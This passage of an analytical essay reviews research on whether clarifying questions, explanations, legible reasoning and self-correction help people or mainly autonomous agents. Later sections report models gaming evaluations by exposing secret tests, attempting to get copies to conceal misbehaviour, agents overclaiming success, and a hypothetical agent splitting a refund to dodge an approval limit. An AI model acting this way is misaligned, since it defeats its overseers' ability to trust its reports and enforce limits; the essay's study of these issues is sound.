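A model that asks clarifying questions needs a person, but only until she answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' agent worked alone once it had its answers, and asking questions increased how much it could finish alone. This evidence suggests that the skill mainly lets a person leave the work to the agent sooner. Some of the researchers want this too. Pu and colleagues, for example, hope their benchmark will help people build "reliable autonomous systems". Anthropic even describes stopping to ask as, in a sense, a form of agency.

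The training experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues cannot show whether learning to ask also helps an agent that has nobody to ask, because both trained a separate model to ask and left the agent unchanged. A direct test would train an agent to ask, take away its means of asking, and compare it with an untrained copy on tasks with missing information. If the trained agent succeeded more often, that would be evidence of transfer.

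Questions keep people involved when the model asks them during the work and they give the user a real decision to make, such as choosing between two fixes. A developer could encourage such questions by rewarding a model for them and testing it with real people. But it is easy to get a model to ask fewer questions. With a short note about a busy executive, Sonnet asked fewer than half as many questions as it asked a waiting supervisor, and a customer who wants the checkout fixed overnight can write a similar note.

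## Who gains from explanations and legible reasoning

Clarifying questions involve a person before or during the work, while explanations and legible reasoning matter afterward, when someone has to decide whether to accept the result. These two skills seem to exist for that person's benefit, so they look like the safest to advance for people without also advancing autonomous systems.

Explaining and reasoning legibly are separate skills, though, because a model writes an explanation for a reader but may produce its working text with no reader in mind. It can work in abbreviations nobody else could follow and then describe the checkout fault clearly, or keep a tidy record of every test and then give the shop's owner an account full of terms she has never heard. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. An explanation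 gives an account of the model's reasoning, which may be wrong, while a legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is right, however the model found it. They note that a model can offer either one without the other.

### Agreement without better decisions

In early studies, people made more accurate decisions with AI explanations than on their own, which made the explanations look useful. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. The explanations may therefore only have led people to rely on a system they should have relied on anyway.

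The researchers chose tasks on which the AI system was about as accurate as an average person, so that people would have something to contribute. The system was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, which participants had to judge positive or negative, and on 65% of a set of logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers recruited 1,626 people online. Some worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

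On all three tasks, people who saw the system's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the system alone. For beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added. No kind of explanation reliably improved on showing just the answer and confidence on any task, even when one of the researchers had picked out the words or written the argument. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

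Language models write much better explanations than highlighted words, but a recent experiment with GPT-4o had a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), the model predicted from a short table of facts whether a student would pass a class or whether somebody earned more than a certain income. The 320 participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and each made 20 decisions. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

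Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, whether it was right or wrong. The separate analysis of right and wrong answers was exploratory, so it deserves less weight, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found six years earlier with a different kind of system.

Some arithmetic shows how little persuasion can do by itself. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on yes-or-no questions, and a person follows it with probability *f* whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy is then

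*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

If an explanation makes her 10 percentage points more likely to follow the model, her accuracy rises by 10 × (2*p* − 1) points. That is 2 points for a model that is right 60% of the time and 8 points for one that is right 90% of the time, so persuasive explanations will appear to help more as models improve. But this kind of help can at most raise her accuracy to that of the model working alone, which happens when she follows every answer. To do better than the model, she has to be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

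### Explanations that a reader can check

In one recent experiment, explanations did help people do this. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They picked questions on which the model was right exactly 60% of the time and divided the participants into four groups of 20. The expert's explanations were the ones Bansal and colleagues had used.

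| What people saw with the model's answer | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations were 24 points more accurate than those who saw only its answers, and they were the only group to do better than the model's own 60%. The groups were small, but explanations made people better both at accepting right answers and at rejecting wrong ones, as one would hope. People shown explanations still missed more than half of the model's mistakes.

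The same researchers found that explanations didn't improve accuracy on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. A separate study with 100 people also found no reliable gain from explanations over the answer alone.

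The difference may arise because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question's text, but can't easily match a verbal description of shapes to a picture. Predictions about whether a student will pass are also hard to check, because nothing in the table of facts about her settles the answer. Ease of checking could also explain why the model's explanations beat the expert's. Bansal and colleagues had to write arguments for wrong options and tried to make them as good as the arguments for right ones, whereas a model that argues for a wrong answer by mistake may leave a visible gap in its argument. Cohen and colleagues did not test this, and a better model's mistakes could be harder to see.

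This suggests that the programmer gains more from "the payment request timed out at 14:02 and the code sent it again at 14:03" than from a fluent paragraph about network reliability, because she can check both times in the log.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

These experiments all used explanations from models that had not been trained to improve people's decisions. Developers usually train models to give correct answers or answers people prefer, and neither measure is a good guide to whether people decide well. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users gave the worst ratings to the most useful decision aid.

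The researchers tried training on people's decisions directly. The task was to say whether a person or an AI model had written a short Reddit post, with the help of hints that did not give a verdict, such as "look for informal language like 'pumped'". They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by leading models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. A language model playing the part of a volunteer was right 76.4% of the time, so models evidently had useful knowledge that their hints did not convey.

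The hints were often misleading. For example, one AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint about the neat balance of the two emotions would make a reader suspect a machine, but a hint about the casual wording would suggest a person. The models tended to comment on casual wording whether a person or an AI had written the post.

Shu and colleagues then trained a small predictor to estimate, from a post and a hint, how likely a person is to answer correctly. They used it to reward a version of the open model Qwen 3.6 for each hint it wrote:

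reward = 1 + ln *q*

Here *q* is the predicted chance of a correct decision, and the reward cannot go below −5. A hint that leads 80% of people to the right answer scores about 0.78, one that leaves them guessing scores 0.31, and one that misleads 80% of them scores −0.61. The researchers also trained three other copies of the model, rewarding one for its own verdict on the post, one for hints that an AI judge preferred, and one for the decisions of simulated people instead of real ones.

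In a randomised test with 693 new participants, people who saw hints from the model trained on human decisions were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who saw hints from the best of the other three copies. All four started as the same model, so the difference comes from the training. Rewarding the model for answering correctly on its own did not make it good at helping people answer correctly. This is the clearest evidence in this section that explanation is partly a separate skill, which a developer can neglect or improve independently.

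But no group worked without hints, so the test does not show how much the best hints add to unaided judgement. The researchers also did not report whether training on human decisions changed the model's own ability to spot AI-written posts, which a test of transfer would need. The 63.7% is well below the 76.4% that a model reached in the earlier stage, though on different posts. Anyone who only wanted to sort posts would leave the person out, for the reason Bansal and colleagues gave in 2020.

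### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Legible reasoning has been tested with people less than explanation has, but one training method was designed to produce it directly. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI began by training a GPT-4-family model on grade-school maths problems and rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

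The remedy was a game between two models. The "prover" writes solutions, and the "verifier", a much smaller model built with roughly a thousandth of the computing power, judges them. Training goes in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score the right ones above the wrong ones, using a list of correct answers.
3. The prover then practises in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and that the verifier finds convincing.
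4. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next set of training examples, so the same trick will not work again, and both models start the next round afresh.

The sneaky role exists because a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier can learn to do so without being right, which is the persuasion problem again. The researchers also tested a prover trained with only that reward. This did not significantly improve people's judgement, although they warn that the test had design flaws.

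Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for the contractors to judge in 45 seconds. By the end they were as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from human examples. Although the model was never trained on the contractors' judgements, writing for a small model had made its solutions clearer to people, which surprised the researchers.

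The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable and produced weak provers, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow. A model seems to learn to write for the verifier it trains against, and a verifier as capable as the model does not need the reasoning spelled out.

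The method has been tested only on easy problems with known answers, such as school maths problems whose solutions people can judge in 45 seconds. A repair to a payment system has no answer key and may take longer to judge.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy a model loses when trained to be legible, because their model used the same text to work out the answer and to present it to a reader. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to be readable and training another to turn the result into something readable.

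Kim and Lee (2026) tried this on a similar set of maths problems with small, older models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it. Then they trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, and rewarded it only if it kept the solver's answer. As before, a sneaky version of the translator tried to make wrong answers convincing.

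The untrained model solved 9.6% of the test problems, and the solver trained for correctness solved 57.0%. A model trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' solved 22.3%, so it improved on the untrained model by about a quarter as much as the solver did. The solver and translator together solved 56.9%, so almost no accuracy was lost. The translator's solutions also tended to become shorter and better structured over the rounds.

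Kim and Lee ran no test with people, so the earlier result only makes it likely that people would find the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee also note that their version of the original method left no room for reasoning before the solution, which could explain some of its poor score.

The translator gives the reader an explanation written after the fact, and the solver's working text stays as obscure as before. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a proof's soundness doesn't depend on how it was found. It matters more for an agent. The programmer can check from a good translation that the repair works, but she needs the working record itself to find out whether the agent opened customers' card details on the way.

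Those records are becoming less reliable for this purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning text is less dependable for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company is investigating the trend.

### From 16 approvals a day to 48

Easier checking also helps agents, even if no agent reads the explanations. Suppose an agent repairs software faster than anyone can review its work, and a programmer needs 30 minutes to check each finished task. In an eight-hour day she can approve 16 tasks. If clearer explanations and records cut the check to 10 minutes, she can approve 48, which would previously have taken three programmers.

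The agent becomes worth using on smaller jobs, even though it is no better at repairs. If the programmer's time costs $60 an hour, checking a task used to cost $30 and now costs $10, so it now makes sense to hand over a repair worth $20 to the shop.

More mistakes can also get through. If the agent gets 80% of its repairs right and the programmer catches nine in ten of the bad ones, about one faulty repair slips past her every three days at the old pace and about one a day at the new pace. Clearer records may help her catch a larger share, as they did for the contractors, but to get back to one every three days she would have to miss only about one in thirty bad repairs instead of one in ten.

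She is still involved, but only to approve the repairs. A developer could use the same clarity to help her steer a repair while it is under way, as Thinking Machines Lab wants, but an employer who pays for 48 repairs has an obvious reason to prefer that she approve them at the end.

### What an agent gains from being readable

In direct use, legible reasoning favors people over autonomous systems more clearly than calibration or clarifying questions do, because an agent working alone has no reader. Writing out steps helps a model reach the right answer, which Kirchner and colleagues mention as a well-known benefit, but the steps don't have to be readable to people. Their prover trained only for correctness kept getting answers right after its text had become unintelligible to people. Requiring readable text cut the possible gain in accuracy by half for the larger models and by about three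 quarters for the smaller ones.

Explanations written for a reader are even less useful to an agent. In the LSAT experiment, the model's answers were the same whether or not people saw an explanation, so people made all of the 24-point gain. But the researchers had fixed those answers in advance, so the model had no way to gain. The Scientist AI design relies on explanation for a related reason, since a system can explain the world without acting in it.

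Cheaper model designs may be pushing the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which text passes through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several AI safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. If a less readable design does more work for the same money, companies selling autonomous work have a financial reason to give up readability.

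The asymmetry may be smaller than it looks, partly because an agent's work can have readers that are not people. Kirchner and colleagues trained a small verifier that got better at picking a correct solution out of a batch of right and wrong ones. An autonomous system could use a verifier like that to choose among its own attempts, with no person involved. Solutions that were clearer to the small model were also clearer to people, so a developer who trains for clarity to one also improves clarity to the other somewhat. Agents that hand work to one another, or resume a job from their own notes, would presumably benefit from clear records too.

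The second reason is that developers may be able to avoid the tax, which is a problem for people who want autonomy to lag. A developer that accepted the tax would have what those people want, a model that is easier to supervise and less capable alone, but its competitors would have no reason to accept it too. If Kim and Lee's approach holds up on harder problems, no developer has to, because a company can train the strongest solver it can and add a translator whenever a person wants a readable answer. The solver would still be just as good at working without people.

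## Whether persistence, self-checking and error recovery also help a person at work

Unlike explanation, persistence, self-checking and error recovery are vital to a model working alone, because even a strong model makes mistakes, and on a long task with no reader it has to find and fix them itself. These skills also help a programmer, who gains when the model catches its own mistakes before she has to. How much she gains depends on the length of the task and on whether she stays to watch.

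### Recovery over fifty steps

Suppose that fixing the shop's checkout takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. As in the earlier 20-step example, its slips are independent and a single uncorrected one spoils the result. The model then has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of fixing the checkout. If it notices and corrects half of its slips, its success rate rises to 99% per step, and its chance of fixing the checkout rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%.

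Suppose a programmer checks every step of the model's work and fixes any errors it misses. The job then succeeds whether or not the model can repair its own errors, so error recovery only changes how much work she has to do. Over 50 steps with a 2% error rate, she can expect to fix one error if the model repairs none, and 0.5 if it repairs half. If each error takes her 20 minutes to fix, the model's repairs save her ten minutes on average.

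| Steps in the task | Agent alone, no recovery | Agent alone, repairing half its slips | Slips left to the programmer, no recovery | Slips left to the programmer, model repairing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2% | 13% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Error recovery halves the programmer's repairs however long the task is. For an agent working alone, its value depends heavily on task length. At ten steps it slightly improves an already decent success rate, and at 50 it turns a likely failure into a likely success. At 200 steps the agent still fails about seven times in eight, even with this skill.

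Real programmers miss things, so error recovery raises their success rate too. In the 20-step example, their gain is only about a third as large as the agent's.

Halving the slips also doubles the length of task that the agent completes on half of its attempts, from about 34 steps to about 69. METR's time horizon measures that length in human working time instead of steps.

### How long a task agents can finish alone

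METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of self-contained software tasks and averages their successful times to get the length of most tasks. It then runs an agent on each task six times and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length. The usual form of the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*

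where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers that METR fits for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 1, so that its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. It would finish a third of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, which makes its 80% horizon one hour.

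A 50% success rate on the curve rarely means that a model has an even chance on each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips, as in the 50-step calculation, can explain only the mixed results. On the tasks it always failed, GPT-5 probably lacked some knowledge or ability that more persistence would not supply, and a person who has it could help the model succeed.

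The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed most of the growth to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. On that account, error recovery is one of the main reasons AI systems can complete longer tasks.

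By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a METR time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted the model's frequent cheating. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR treats none of these as a robust measurement. The last usable measurement from that set of tasks was therefore the one for Mythos Preview,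 at least 16 hours.

In November METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. The title of METR's own write-up, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

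The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

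Making a task ten times longer does not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. The paper found that difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

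METR's tasks are also the kind in which a person matters least. They have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and the people who set the human completion times had little or no background on the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running a test.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. He says that, at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Naam is a critic arguing a case, but his point agrees with METR's own warning about messy work. A long horizon on clean tasks does not show that an employer can leave an agent unsupervised in her own business.

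### Learning to correct mistakes

Language models were poor at correcting themselves until recently. In 2023, researchers who asked models to review their reasoning and try again without new information often found no improvement. Some models did worse because they changed right answers as well as wrong ones. Several promising earlier results had depended on researchers telling the model which answers were wrong, which nobody does for an agent working alone.

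Training models to correct themselves worked better than instructing them to. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour based on rewards, to favour second attempts that improved on the first. Agents also have an advantage over a model that only rereads its own argument, because a failed command usually returns an error message, which is new evidence.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes improved self-correction. When one of the model's subagents (copies to which it hands part of the work) returned wrong information, the model worked out why and fixed the cause instead of simply retrying. Testers told Anthropic that earlier versions would acknowledge a bad habit and then immediately repeat it, and that this was the first model they had seen follow through. In an outside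 evaluation, Mythos Preview also made false claims of success significantly less often than Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks.

These are mostly impressions gathered by the company that built the model, but the card also reports the model's limits. Anthropic's reliability engineers, who keep its services running, concluded that the model still could not be left alone to deal with faults in a live system. It frequently mistook correlation for causation and did not switch to a different hypothesis when it needed to. For example, if a shop's checkout double-charged more customers from the day the shop changed its logo, such a model might restore the old logo.

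### Claimed success and verified success

Self-monitoring also includes judging whether a task is finished. Agents that overestimate their chances beforehand tend to overestimate their results too. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026) measured how much agents overestimate their results. They gave agents 35 jobs, each requiring them to install a code analysis tool and run it on an open-source project. Success required real output about that project, which the researchers checked by hand.

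They compared four agent designs, three from earlier work and one of their own called AnalysisAgent, on four language models. These are the results on the two models with which the agents did best:

| Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2: claimed | DeepSeek-V3.2: verified | Gemini 3 Flash: claimed | Gemini 3 Flash: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 49% | 3% | 93% | 23% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100% | 57% | 87% | 63% |
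| ExecutionAgent | 50% | 57% | 86% | 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | 94% | 91% | 97% | 94% |

The older agents often declared the job complete after only confirming that the tool was installed or running it on a toy example. ExecutionAgent on DeepSeek is an exception, since it seems to have claimed less success than it achieved, as it also did on the small GPT-5-nano (30% claimed, 40% verified). The claimed rates average three runs and the verified rates come from one, which could explain differences of that size but not a gap like Mini-SWE-Agent's 43 points.

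An agent can also mistake success for failure. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent analysed the file-transfer program curl and correctly reported three warnings. But an outdated status message led it to conclude that its environment had failed, and the run counted as a failure.

Accurate self-assessment is useful to a person even if she does all the repairs herself. Mini-SWE-Agent on DeepSeek always reports that a job is finished, so the programmer learns nothing from the report and has to check all 35 jobs to find the 15 bad ones. With AnalysisAgent on Gemini, only two of the 35 jobs were bad. She may still want to check them all, but she could reasonably start with the important ones.

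Self-checking had a larger effect when the agent worked alone. Whenever AnalysisAgent declared a job complete, a separate call to the same model compared the evidence with what the tool's output should look like. If the check rejected the claim, the agent had to continue. In a test on DeepSeek, AnalysisAgent succeeded on 89% of the jobs with this check and 69% without it. The difference is about seven jobs in a single run, so its exact size is uncertain. When a different model, Gemini, did the checking, the success rate was 80%. This suggests that the check helped mainly by sending the agent back to work, and that using a different model as the checker was not essential.

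But persistence without a diagnosis mostly wasted time. Failed runs took about 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones and lasted four times as long. RAG-Agent used all 120 of its permitted attempts trying to build one analysis tool with different versions and settings, and never found out that a C++ compiler was missing. An experienced programmer watching the run might have noticed this within a few attempts.

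### A programmer who waits and one who leaves

Thinking Machines Lab took its quotation about hands-on use from the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic wrote there that in a "hands-on-keyboard" pattern "the benefits of the model were less clear", and that some users found it too slow. But early testers who left it to work could "set and forget" tasks of many hours for the first time.

This is the most direct evidence that the autonomy skills help less when a person is present, but it is based on users' impressions, with no measurements. The complaint about speed also suggests a simple explanation, that an agent saves little time for a user who waits while it works. Suppose a repair would take a programmer 120 minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends 10 minutes describing it, the agent works for 60, and she reviews the result for 30. The job takes 100 minutes if she waits at her desk, but only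 40 minutes of her time if she does other work while the agent runs.

If the agent spends another 50 minutes checking and correcting its own work, the programmer's review falls to 15 minutes. A programmer who waits for the agent then needs 135 minutes, which is longer than doing the repair herself, while one who leaves needs 25. Better self-checking slows the first programmer and speeds up the second, with no change in what either of them knows. A faster model would reduce the wait, so some of this difference may be temporary.

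The card also describes gains for people who were clearly involved in the work. In code review, the model caught subtle bugs that other capable models had missed and identified their causes. When a service failed, the model had often found the unusual readings by the time an engineer had opened two dashboards. This help depends on the model searching and checking on its own, but the engineer still decides what to do.

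The same skill can make the person's part harder. Anthropic found that the model's mistakes were subtler and took longer to verify, and several engineers said that their ability to check and steer the work had become the bottleneck. If a model fixes its easy mistakes, the remaining ones are hard to see. In the 50-step example, the programmer has half as many mistakes to fix, but if each takes her 40 minutes to find instead of 20, she saves no time. The model's terse notes added to the difficulty because they often left out context the reader didn't have, though better instructions helped.

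### METR's trials with software developers

Experiments with developers should show whether models that work more independently have made people faster. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers choose tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

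METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten developers came back and 47 new ones joined.

| Trial | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

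The change is in the direction we would expect if better agents help people at work, but both later intervals include zero effect. METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of any improvement, and Bowley warns against posts that cite it as an 18% productivity gain.

The trial broke down partly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the most enthusiastic users stayed away. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, which also helps explain the difference. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the true gain.

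Some of this was already happening in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large open-ended ones that were hard to write up.

METR also had trouble timing developers who used agents, because the developers often did something unrelated while the agent worked. Freeing a person to do other things may be the main benefit of an agent's persistence, but a trial that records hours per task has difficulty measuring it.

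The trials cannot isolate the effect of persistence or error recovery, because the tools changed in almost every way from one trial to the next. Other evidence cannot either, and most of it relies on people's own estimates. In a METR (2026) survey, users of AI tools reported a median speed-up of three times but a median gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated in hindsight that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times, around when the first trial was finding a slowdown. METR's own staff, who know the trial's result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

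The amount of code people produce is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

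In November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores on a set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to people using models as research assistants while staying in control of the work. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The two figures measure different things, since research also depends on computing power, but the first trial is also a strong reason not to take the 12 literally.

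Models that can work alone for hours seem to be making at least some people much more productive, though no experiment has measured by how much. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part at Anthropic.

### Pursuing a goal unsupervised

A model can persist, check itself and recover from errors while following steps that a programmer wrote. When it pursues a goal unsupervised, it also chooses the steps.

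These skills help people most when they know what they want but not how to get it. Anthropic's reliability team in London had to set up a model for colleagues in another time zone, on a system that none of the team knew. Mythos Preview worked through the setup one error at a time, looking at how similar systems were arranged and at earlier changes to the code. The engineers could tell whether the result worked, even though they hadn't known how to achieve it.

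These skills help much less when the outcome is hard to define. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's more general explanation is that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

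Staff at Anthropic also credited Mythos Preview with several independent research contributions in its first weeks, but these turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and such persistence can be mistaken for good judgement.

Goal pursuit combined with persistence also creates a danger that the other skills don't create by themselves. Training a model to get past obstacles doesn't teach it which obstacles are deliberate. Suppose the shop's payment system blocks refunds over $500 without the owner's approval. An agent that must refund $600 could treat the block as an error to recover from and send two refunds of $300. One tester watched Mythos Preview set up software on an unsupported machine by downloading a program built for a different system and patching it until it ran. That was resourceful,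 but on a machine with security restrictions the same behaviour could be a breach.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI also told METR that its internal monitoring had caught attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and had found a higher rate of attempts to deceive people or get round restrictions.

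METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so open, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer of these tendencies, since the model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has reported similar but rare behaviour in Mythos Preview, which took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks that users had set.

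A programmer who is present can refuse the second $300 refund, but one who comes back in the morning finds the task completed, and the agent's report may not mention the rule it got around. Stating the limit in the request would help with agents that break rules nobody has told them about, as those tested by Huang and colleagues did. It would help less with the incidents OpenAI reported, in which the model was trying to get around existing restrictions.

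## Whether the two sets of skills improve together

An experiment on a single skill holds the rest of the model fixed, but a new release usually differs from the last in almost every way. Comparing releases therefore addresses a broader question, whether models that get better at working alone also get better at working with people. Benchmark scores are the most plentiful evidence but the least direct, because hardly any benchmarks involve people. Experiments that compare people, models, and the two together are more direct. Training experiments could settle the question, but few measure both abilities.

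### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, condenses each model's benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how quickly scores climb as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale (145.4) but different slopes, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

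The formula gives each model only one ability, so the index cannot reveal a separate skill. But it would fit the scores poorly if models with the same capability often scored 90% on one of these tests and 30% on the other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that errors in fit are small across 39 benchmarks.

Principal component analysis looks for patterns without assuming that there is only one. Picture a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with every column rescaled to the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. The second is the weighted sum that spreads them out most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of all the variation in the table. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the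 first component's share is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With twelve unrelated benchmarks, that is one twelfth, or 8%. If every pair correlates at 0.79, it is 81%.

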